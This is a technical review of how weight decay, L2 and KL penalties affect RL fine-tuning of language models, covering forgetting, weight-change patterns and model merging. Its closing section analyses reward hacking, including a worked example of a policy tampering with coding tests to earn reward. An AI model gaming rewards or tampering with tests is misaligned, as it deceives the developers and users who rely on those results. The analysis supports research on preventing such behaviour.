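Han and colleagues also varied the decay during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the OLMo-2 models on two sets of maths and reasoning problems with decay of 0, 0.1 and 1.0, three learning rates and three batch sizes, for a total of 216 runs. They wanted to check that the benefit of pretraining decay held under all these settings, and it did. They draw no conclusion about the fine-tuning decay. On the larger problem set, the total shrinkage in the runs with decay would range from about 0.5% to two thirds, so these runs could help answer that question for supervised fine-tuning.

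### L2 penalties on robot policies

The strongest results in favour of weight penalties in reinforcement learning come from simulated robots. Liu and colleagues (2019) tested four algorithms on nine tasks with five random seeds each. They counted a result as an improvement if the average reward was above a minimum for the task and more than one standard deviation above the average without a regulariser.

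By this measure, an L2 penalty on the policy network helped in 19 of the 36 combinations, and an entropy bonus helped in 16. Neither clearly hurt in any combination. But the ranking depended on the algorithm. With A2C, an older policy-gradient method, the entropy bonus helped on seven tasks and L2 on three.

One task, in which PPO trains a simulated humanoid to walk, shows that the two regularisers do different things:

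| Regulariser | Reward | Policy entropy | Length of weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,485 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 3,805 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 | 8,148 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. Both regularisers greatly raised the entropy, but only L2 raised the reward much. Liu and colleagues infer that higher entropy alone doesn't explain the gain. They conjecture that small weights make the network easier to optimise and less likely to overfit to the movements sampled during training.

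The humanoid result is extreme because PPO with its default settings didn't reach a reasonable solution on this task without a regulariser. But poor settings don't fully explain L2's advantage. When the researchers repeated the comparison on five tasks with five randomly drawn sets of training settings, L2 still did better on average than the entropy bonus.

They also found that an L2 penalty inside Adam did slightly better than AdamW's decoupled decay, the reverse of what Loshchilov and Hutter found for images. Penalising only the policy usually worked best. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms also train a value network, which predicts future reward, but penalising that network helped far less often. GRPO has no value network, so this question doesn't arise.

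These results are hard to transfer to language models because the robot policies started from random weights and because the penalty had a large effect on those weights. In the humanoid task, the weight vector ended up 72% shorter than without a penalty. At the usual language-model settings, decay alone would need about 13 million steps to shorten a weight vector that much.

L2 doesn't always help robot policies either. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025) tested strengths from 0.0001 to 0.1 on networks whose units communicate in pulses. The penalty applied to both the policy and a second network that predicted the robot's movements. Performance worsened steadily as the penalty grew. The paper attributes this to fresh data arriving throughout training, so that overfitting was not a central concern. Reinforcement learning on language models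 also generates fresh responses throughout training, but from a fixed set of prompts.

### The one ablation on a language model

Garg and colleagues appear to have published the only direct comparison of reinforcement learning on a language model with and without weight decay, as a small part of a paper on another topic.

Qwen3-8B was trained to judge answers. It read a question and two candidate answers, reasoned about them, and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. It earned up to 1 point for rating the right answer above the wrong one and lost up to 2 points otherwise.

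The paper is mainly about CoRPO, a change to GRPO. Suppose a failed response gets a reward of −1 and its group averages −1.125. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline, so the response gets a positive advantage of 0.125 and becomes more likely. CoRPO keeps the baseline at or above a threshold, which is 0 here, so the same response gets an advantage of −1.

To test whether CoRPO needed weight decay, Garg and colleagues set it to 0 instead of their usual 0.1. They used no KL penalty or entropy bonus and made only one update per batch. They trained the model to judge answers to coding problems and tested it after 200 steps, with maths problems as the unfamiliar task.

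| Test | Decay 0.1 | No decay |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, at least one of 16 attempts right | 83% | 89% |
| Coding, average accuracy | 56% | 59% |
| Maths, at least one of 16 attempts right | 82% | 84% |
| Maths, average accuracy | 53% | 55% |

The model without decay did better on all four measures, but with longer training the model with decay closed much of the gap, especially in average accuracy. Garg and colleagues suggest that decay dampened the updates, and that CoRPO already restrains the model enough because it learns mostly from failed responses. They call for further study and used a decay of 0.1 in all their main experiments.

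Decay is unlikely to have caused these differences. Over 200 steps it would shrink the weights by at most 0.002%. A weight of 0.02 would move by $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is less than half of a typical Adam step. Even if a logit were the product of 100 decaying weights, it would shrink by only 0.2%.

Random variation between runs is a more likely explanation. A tiny difference in the weights can change one sampled token, which alters the rest of that response and then the next update. Two runs that differ slightly at first can therefore end up as far apart as two runs with different random seeds, and either one could perform better.

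The tests were also small. The coding set had 196 problems, so the largest gap in the table is about 12 problems, and the 2-point gap on maths is about three. If the two models had answered separate random sets of coding problems, luck in the choice of problems alone would produce a typical difference of 3.5 points. They answered the same problems, which reduces this kind of luck but not the variation between runs. Garg and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no repeated runs.

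The paper's main results also come from CoRPO with a decay of 0.1, but the share of maths problems with at least one right attempt is 90.1% there, against 82% in the comparison above. This gap, probably due to the length of training, is four times as large as the effect of the decay setting.

By contrast, *Hyperbolic Multimodal Continual Learning* (2026) used five paired seeds to test AdamW's weight decay, at values between 0 and 0.01, on a model that links images and text as it learned a series of tasks. Changing the decay had no noticeable effect on the final scores or on how much the model forgot earlier tasks, and the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. The experiment didn't involve reinforcement learning or a text-generating model, but the null result is what we would expect if decay is too weak to matter.

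There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for plain GRPO or PPO on a language model, or for LoRA. LoRA would be interesting to test because weight decay there can be strong enough to have a noticeable effect, and it pulls the model towards its starting point.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

A useful first test, which needs no training, would be to multiply all the weights that decay would affect in a pretrained model by 0.9999 and compute the KL divergence from the original model on a varied set of prompts. This would measure the direct effect of 1,000 steps of decay at the usual settings. Repeating the test at 0.999 and 0.99 would show how much decay it takes to change the outputs noticeably. The arithmetic above suggests that the first result would be very small, but a network's sensitivity is hard to predict.

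The full experiment would train one model with one GRPO recipe and change only the weight decay. Comparing 0 with 0.1 is not enough, because 0.1 is close to no decay. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ over 1,000 steps, values of 1, 10 and 50 would shrink a weight by 0.1%, 1% and 5% if no gradient updates opposed the decay. At 50, the decay on a weight of 0.02 is as large as a typical Adam step, so higher values would probably just damage the model.

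The pull towards the starting weights needs its own range of coefficients because it is tiny at first, so its coefficient can be much larger without harm. A coefficient of 1,000 would reduce the movement of a steadily drifting weight by about 37% over the run. Comparing both penalties at the same coefficient would therefore be of little use.

Each setting would need several random seeds. If scores typically varied by 2 points between runs that differed only in their seed, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% reliability would take about 16 runs per setting. That would take a lot of compute for a model with 8 billion parameters, so it would make sense to start with a smaller one.

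The researchers would also have to confirm that the decay changes the weights. They could run one step with the gradient and Adam's moving averages set to zero, then check whether the 32-bit weights have changed. Otherwise, rounding could make two of the settings they are comparing identical without their noticing.

The runs should be compared at equal reward as well as at equal numbers of steps, because a penalty that slows learning lowers the reward and also leaves the model closer to where it began. At each comparison point, the researchers would record the entropy, the KL divergence from the starting model on both training and unrelated prompts, and the accuracy on tasks outside the training set. Matching runs with the more familiar KL penalty and no weight decay would show whether decay achieves anything that the KL penalty doesn't.

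## Weight change, output change and forgetting in trained models

Penalising weight changes protects a model's old abilities only to the extent that those changes damage them, and the same is true of penalising output changes. One way to compare the two penalties is to fine-tune many models, measure how much each model's weights and outputs have changed, and check which measurement better predicts the loss of old abilities.

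*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) made this comparison while trying to explain why reinforcement learning seems to damage a model's other abilities less than SFT does.

### Forgetting after SFT and after reinforcement learning

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three tasks: solving maths problems, answering chemistry questions, and choosing the right calls to software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the learning rate and other settings. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. For maths and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

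The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. They then compared the least forgetting each method could achieve at a given accuracy on the new task.

Both GRPO and SFT raised accuracy on the new task, but GRPO hardly changed the other scores while SFT lowered them substantially. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed a similar pattern when the team trained it to pick up a can in simulation and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger size didn't prevent it.

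The models' internal activations also changed less under reinforcement learning than under SFT. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the similarity score between the original and fine-tuned models' activations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. A score of 1 means the same paragraphs remain close to each other.

The team tried weight decay, found no significant effect on the results, and left it at 0 in the main runs. They give no figures, so this adds little to Garg and colleagues' comparison. Their learning rates for reinforcement learning were unusually high, up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but even at that rate a decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight by only 0.5% over 1,000 steps.

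### Which measure of change tracks forgetting

Running reinforcement learning on a language model hundreds of times would be expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small substitute called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. If the image shows a 6, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Many different output distributions are therefore equally good, as with most prompts to a language model.

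The researchers trained a network on 500 digit images and 500 images of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. In reinforcement learning, the network could settle on any correct labels, while in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the researchers chose the labels. In one version of SFT, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. In another, they used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

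These choices require different amounts of change. Suppose the original network splits its probability equally among the five even labels when it sees a 6. Always answering 0 then has a reverse KL divergence of $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ nats from the original, and splitting equally between 0 and 4 has a divergence of $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ nats. Keeping the original split has a divergence of zero, and all three are always right.

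Each method produced about 500 networks, using 15 learning rates, two schedules and checkpoints taken during training. For each measure of change, the team fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting. The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit, which is the share of variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | Taken on | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Outputs | 0.96 |
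| Reverse KL | Outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences) | Outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance, weighted by the Fisher matrix | Weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm (largest singular value of the change) | Weights | 0.58 |
| L2 distance | Outputs | 0.56 |
| L2 distance | Activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance (sum of absolute differences) | Activations | 0.52 |
| L1 distance | Weights | 0.34 |

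Forgetting plotted against forward KL fell on a single curve for networks trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning. Some networks forgot little even though their weights changed a lot, while others forgot a lot after small weight changes.

KL did surprisingly well, given that the team measured output changes on digits and forgetting on clothing. The Fisher-weighted distance did much worse, despite the apparent advantage of using clothing images to determine which weights mattered.

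But measuring outputs isn't enough by itself, since the L2 distance between output probabilities did slightly worse than two of the weight measures. This may be because it hardly registers changes in small probabilities. If a label's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.001, a further fall to 0.00001 increases the L2 distance for that label by about 1% but doubles the label's contribution to the forward KL.

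The table covers only a small image network with ten possible outputs, and it omits the plain L2 distance between weights, which L2-SP penalises. The L1 result can't be used to infer how L2 would have performed. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.71 for KL and attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy. They also say they cannot explain why a large KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge.

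Correlation alone couldn't show that the output change matters, since longer or more aggressive training might increase both KL and forgetting. The team therefore ran SFT on labels drawn from the always-right distribution closest to the original network's. This is the original distribution with the wrong labels removed and the rest rescaled. (The team defines "closest" by forward KL, which is infinite for any distribution that rules out a label the original allowed. The same distribution minimises the reverse KL, which is finite.)

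This version of SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning had about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. So what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

Although KL predicts forgetting well, penalising it may not be a good way to reduce forgetting. The relationship held for training methods that mostly weren't designed to keep KL low. With a penalty, training would favour changes that the KL estimate misses, such as changes to outputs on other prompts, and the relationship might no longer hold.

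### Why sampling from the policy keeps it close

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways that could explain its smaller output changes. It trains on the policy's own samples, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld's team separated the two effects on the chemistry questions by adding two methods. One sampled from the current policy but learned only from right answers. The other, SimPO, learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers that the policy hadn't written.

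The first method behaved like GRPO and the second like SFT. At equal accuracy on the new task, the methods that used the policy's own samples had a smaller KL shift and had forgotten less. Learning from wrong answers wasn't the main cause of this difference.

The team supports this with a theorem about rewards of 0 and 1. Imagine sampling from the policy and discarding every wrong response. What remains follows the policy's distribution restricted to right responses, which is closer to the policy in reverse KL than any other always-right distribution. Now fit the policy to this distribution and repeat. Under the theorem's assumptions, the process converges to

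$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $P^*$ is the set of always-right policies and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the model can represent. The formula contains no penalty, so the closeness comes entirely from the sampling.

The proof assumes a finite number of responses. It also assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, a class with a particular geometry that, the team notes, neural networks don't generally have. Finally, it assumes that these policies give every response some probability and that some of them are always right. Taken literally, these last two assumptions conflict whenever a wrong response exists, so the result has to describe a limit.

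A further assumption is that each round completes the fit, or that the fitting errors add up to a finite total. Ordinary policy-gradient training instead takes one small step per round, which makes a difference even in the earlier three-response example. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the KL-penalised optimum in that example approaches the closest always-right policy, in which the usual right answer B is still five times as likely as the unusual right answer C.

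Plain gradient ascent on three separate logits doesn't end there. The expected reward's gradient for each logit is $p_i(r_i - J)$, where $J$ is the current average reward. B's logit therefore rises faster than C's, simply because B is already more likely. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, B is about 60 times as likely as C. (A natural-gradient step would raise both logits equally and keep the ratio at five.)

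| Policy that is right 99% of the time | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|
| Closest possible | 1.14 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1.26 |
| SFT on examples that all use C | about 2.9 |

Policy gradients don't find the closest policy here, but they get much closer to it than SFT on an unusual set of examples does. This fits the experiments, which show only that reinforcement learning stays relatively close to its starting policy. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better.

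### A weaker correlation in other language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve Countdown puzzles. They measured forgetting on the other two tasks, on competition maths and on two safety datasets.

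Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Countdown puzzle with SFT raised its puzzle accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 36.4 points. Training it with GRPO raised puzzle accuracy by 60.4 points, and its other scores improved slightly.

The relationship with KL was less consistent. The table shows the forward KL from the starting model, followed by the average drop in score on the other tests, in percentage points. "Own answers" means SFT on correct answers that the starting model wrote, and "other answers" means SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

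| Model and new task | Own answers | Other answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

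GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows.

Across all 18 models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. A straight line would therefore account for 0.27 of the variation, well below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues got from a curve. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples per model and combined tasks whose KL was measured on different prompts. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no forgetting, while SFT on general knowledge gave the Qwen model a KL of only 3.0, yet it lost 14 points. The same KL therefore doesn't mean the same amount of forgetting on every task. These differences in scale don't fully explain the weak correlation, since correlating the ranks gives only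 about 0.54.

Chen's team also tested whether the explicit KL penalty was protecting the GRPO models from forgetting. Removing the penalty (changing $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0) left the trade-off between learning and forgetting about the same for every model and task except the Llama models trained to follow instructions. This is the clearest evidence that KL can predict forgetting even when the KL penalty does little to prevent it. The penalty probably made little difference because on-policy sampling had already kept the policy close to the starting model.

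Their other comparisons also suggest that forgetting depends on the samples used for training. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little on most tasks. SFT on the starting model's own answers still caused severe forgetting, so using examples from an earlier version of the same model isn't enough to prevent it. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting.

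To explain why, they modelled a policy's knowledge as bell curves on a line. If the policy is a single bell curve that must move to a new target, learning from its own samples destroys slightly more of the old knowledge than learning from the target's samples (0.70 of the overlap against 0.64). If the policy already has a second bell curve for new material, learning from its own samples moves that curve and leaves the first nearly intact, while learning from the target's samples makes the first curve lose 0.12 of its overlap. A language model is presumably more like the second case. In the same simulation, learning from the policy's own samples also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far enough away.

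### How little the weights move

Reinforcement learning moves the weights less than SFT as well, so weight change could be part of the explanation after all. Zhu and colleagues, whose bound on the size of a single update appeared earlier, start from a similar idea to that of *RL's Razor*. Suppose one update fits the policy to an improved target $\tilde q_\beta$, which has the same form as the KL-penalised optimum. For a small enough update from $\theta$ to $\theta^+$, they prove that

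$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\theta^+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le (1+o(1))\, D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q_\beta \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that vanishes as the target approaches the current policy. The policy thus moves no further than the target is away. They argue that clipping imposes a similar limit on small steps even without a KL penalty. Neither limits the total distance.

For the total, they compared published models with the models that training started from, and counted the weights that were identical in bfloat16.

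| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT, mixed tasks | 2.8% |
| The resulting 1.5B model | GRPO, maths | 53.8% |
| The same 1.5B model | GRPO, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO, maths | 91.7% |

Across all the models, the share ranged from 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning and from 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. In most of these comparisons, the amount of training and the learning rate differed as well as the method. The comparison between the two 14-billion-parameter models is the fairest, because both started from the same weights and reached similar results in maths.

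The ranges for SFT and reinforcement learning can overlap. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined another set of models and found one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with only 47%.

For two models that both teams examined, Wu's team found 70% and 77% of the weights unchanged, while Zhu's team found 46% and 54%. At least part of the gap is probably because Wu's team ignored any change below 0.00001. For a weight of 0.001, the next number in bfloat16 is only 0.0000076 away, so a real change in the stored value can fall below that threshold.

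### A small subnetwork or a rounding effect

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues interpreted such figures as evidence that reinforcement learning changes only a small subnetwork. If so, that would be a simple explanation for the lack of forgetting, since information stored in the unchanged weights would not be lost.

But rounding to bfloat16 produces the same pattern. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a weight of 0.02 needs about 60 Adam steps in the same direction before its stored value changes, or several thousand if the steps have random signs. Many weights will therefore look unchanged even though they received updates throughout training.

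Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by repeating their training in 32-bit precision. The models performed identically even though every weight now changed, so the apparent subnetwork was evidently unnecessary for the results. The weight changes also had full rank, meaning they acted in every available direction.

Zhu's team agrees that rounding makes the unchanged weights visible, and most of these weights did change when the team raised the learning rate. But it argues that rounding hides a real pattern in where the larger changes fall. The team compared five models that different groups had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, using different data and algorithms. In a typical layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of any two models had changed in both, compared with roughly 43% if the locations had been random. The changes also formed stripes along particular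 rows and columns.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which parts of some layers were rotated or reordered without changing what the network computed. After training, the changes in those layers overlapped with those in an unmodified run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. The two models started with identical outputs but changed in different places because their weights expressed the same function differently.

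The bias in location seems real but moderate, and the sharp division into changed and unchanged weights comes from rounding. Neither observation shows whether the location of the changes affects forgetting. Testing that would require moving the changes to other weights, keeping accuracy on the new task equal, and measuring performance on the old tasks.

Zhu's team ran half of such an experiment by freezing selected weights. They defined the "principal" weights of each matrix as the largest entries in its low-rank approximation. Reinforcement learning tended to avoid these and change small weights instead, partly because small weights need less movement to cross a rounding threshold. Training only the principal weights gave the worst results. Training only the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training in KL and final accuracy. The team judged these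 runs by KL and accuracy on the new task, so the results don't show which weights can be changed with less harm to old abilities.

### Singular values that hardly change

A weight matrix rotates its inputs, stretches them by its singular values and rotates the result. Zhu's team found that reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the most strongly stretched directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. They saw the same pattern in models trained as agents and models trained on human preferences, and concluded that reinforcement learning preserves the structure of the pretrained weights.

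*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, weakens that interpretation. It examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 reinforcement-learning updates. The singular values had changed by about 0.01% of each matrix's overall size, which accounted for only about 3% of the length of the weight change. These figures imply that the weights had moved by roughly 0.3% of their size.

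A small random change would also leave the singular values nearly constant. A 1,500 by 1,500 matrix has 2.25 million entries but only 1,500 singular values, so a small random step has about 1/1,500 of its squared length in directions that change them. That is $\sqrt{1/1500} \approx 2.6\%$ of the step's length, close to what the team measured.

The team adjusted this comparison for the dimensions of each matrix. On a scale where a random direction scores 1, reinforcement learning averaged between 1.02 and 1.35, depending on the kind of matrix. The SFT stage that had produced the starting model scored between 89 and 1,364. Reinforcement learning therefore makes small changes with no strong tendency to avoid or favour changing the singular values, and SFT is the unusual case.

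The small changes in singular values are mostly unnecessary. Restoring the original singular values after training, while keeping the new rotations, preserved most of the model's gains. Putting the new singular values into the original model did not produce comparable gains.

They then trained models with the singular values fixed from the start. Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 15.6% to 47.0%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary AdamW training. The sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of its squared singular values, so fixing the singular values also fixes the sum of squared weights. For every matrix trained this way, an L2 penalty centred on zero would have had the same value before and after training, even though the model's accuracy tripled.

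### What merging shows about the space between models

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models sometimes gives a model with the strengths of both. It also tests whether models that lie between the two in weight space still perform well. Wu's team merged pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and tested the results on school maths problems. The merged SFT models did better than the average of the two models they were made from, while the merged reinforcement-learning models did worse than that average with every standard merging method the team tried.

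In two pairs of models trained with reinforcement learning, the weight changes within each pair were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. This is compatible with Zhu's finding that separate runs tend to change the same weights, because two runs can change the same weight by unrelated amounts. If two changes are at right angles and equally long, averaging the two models' weights gives a model that is only 0.71 times as far from the starting point as either of them. That doesn't mean the averaged model keeps the best of their behaviour.

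Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to these nearly perpendicular changes. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and changes that don't overlap should interfere less. Their remedy relies partly on sensitivity rather than distance. Where two models have changed the same weight, it keeps one of the changes, chosen using Fisher information. They report that it does substantially better than the standard methods.

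*ISO* reports more success with simple merging. It combined three specialists, for coding, tool use and long documents, all trained by reinforcement learning from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The best specialist averaged 60.8 over ten measures. Adding scaled versions of the three weight changes gave 61.9, and a method that kept the original singular values gave 63.8. With two 1.5-billion-parameter specialists, simple addition scored 41.9, slightly above the better specialist's 41.2.

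*ISO* merged models with different skills, whereas Wu's failed mergers combined two models trained for maths. Wu and colleagues also suggest that training had changed more of the weights in the agent models used in earlier merging work, much as it does in SFT models. Nobody has yet shown which difference matters, so we can't conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning generally merge badly.

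### Equal distances with unequal losses

Shenfeld's table left out the plain L2 distance. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, ran an experiment for another purpose that holds this distance fixed.

They took the weight change from a finished reinforcement-learning run and kept only its strongest direction in each matrix, which is its rank-1 part. Then they enlarged this part until it was as long as the original change:

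$$\Delta \hat W^{(1)} = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|\Delta W^{(1)}\|_F}\,\Delta W^{(1)}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Each altered matrix is therefore as far from its starting value as before, and L2-SP would penalise both versions equally.

According to earlier work that Ye and colleagues cite, the altered models reason about as well as the originals. But they did worse on other abilities. The table shows the scores for one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

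| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Full change | Strongest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder general knowledge | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Among the four models changed only by reinforcement learning, 15 of 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. A fifth model, whose training also included SFT, improved on three of the four tests.

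Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded directions help maintain the other abilities. The damage could instead have come from enlarging the strongest direction. The rank-1 part was only a small share of the original change, so enlarging it moved the weights much further in that direction than training had. Testing the rank-1 part without enlarging it would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, a model's L2 distance from its starting weights doesn't determine what it loses.

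Even a tiny weight change does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. Zeroing two super weights reduced OLMo-1B to near-guessing on a science test. If the model's weights are typically around 0.02, this changed them by at most about 0.16% of their overall size. That is half the relative change in the long reinforcement-learning run that *ISO* examined, which produced a model that reasons better.

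When we know how training produced a small weight change, the change suggests that the update was gentle and that most of the original structure remains in the weights. But Luo and colleagues showed in small transformers that a model can stay near its starting weights, and keep its internal knowledge, while its output changes. Developers have to run a fine-tuned model on the prompts they care about to find out whether it still behaves as it did.

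## What each penalty does against reward hacking and unwanted generalisation

Besides preserving a model's old abilities, developers use penalties to stop it from exploiting a flawed reward and from carrying a bad habit learned on one topic into others. Researchers have tested the KL penalty against both problems, but there is much less evidence on weight penalties.

### Why a limit on divergence limits reward hacking

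A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that an earlier model wrote. It tends to be most accurate on similar responses, so it is less likely to make large errors when the policy stays close to the reference.

The divergence also limits how much an average score can change. Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $K$ be the policy's reverse KL from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound on the rise $\Delta$ in the average score, which holds for every $t > 0$:

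$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The average can therefore rise by at most $2\sigma$ at 2 nats and $4\sigma$ at 8 nats. The same argument limits how far the average can fall. This reasoning applies to the responses' true quality as well as to the reward model's score, so when the divergence is small, quality can't improve or worsen much.

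With rewards of 0 and 1, how well a KL penalty protects against reward hacking depends on whether the model can earn the reward honestly. Suppose the reference model tampers with a coding problem's tests once in 1,000 responses, and tampering always earns the reward. If it also solves the problem honestly in half its responses, the optimal policy under the penalty keeps honest solutions about 500 times as likely as tampering, because both earn the same reward. If it never solves the problem honestly, only tampering earns the reward, and the optimal policy tampers in 0.3% of responses with $\beta = 1$, in 96% with $\beta = 0.1$, and in almost all with $\beta = 0.04$.

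### An effect like early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences, then optimised the policy against a proxy.

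As training went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ are fitted constants ($\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is not the penalty strength). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{RL}} - 1}$. Larger proxy models and more preference data gave better gold scores.

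When they then varied the strength of the KL penalty, the curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the score was no higher than without a penalty. Training without the penalty and stopping sooner could have reached the same gold score at the same divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

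The penalty still has some use, since a run that settles at a safe distance needs less supervision than one that someone must stop in time. But choosing the right penalty strength takes the same knowledge of the true reward as choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's limit on each step seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

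The same KL can also correspond to different amounts of hacking under different methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the weights unchanged and picks the one of $n$ responses with the highest proxy score. Its KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning used far more KL, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise the proxy. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

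The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy directly on preference data, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

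If a reward model has seen more comparisons, a policy should be able to move further before it starts exploiting errors. Aouad and colleagues ask how much further. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward, and each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

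The $K$ part is the earlier bound. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the rest. The divergence budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger budget can't raise the limit on the true reward, and it risks over-optimising the proxy.

The experiment used 1,000 prompts with 300 comparisons per prompt. If each response suits only its own prompt, the useful budget is about $\log 601 \approx 6.4$ nats. Ten times as many comparisons per prompt would raise the budget to 8.7 nats and raise the limit on the gain from $3.6\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$.

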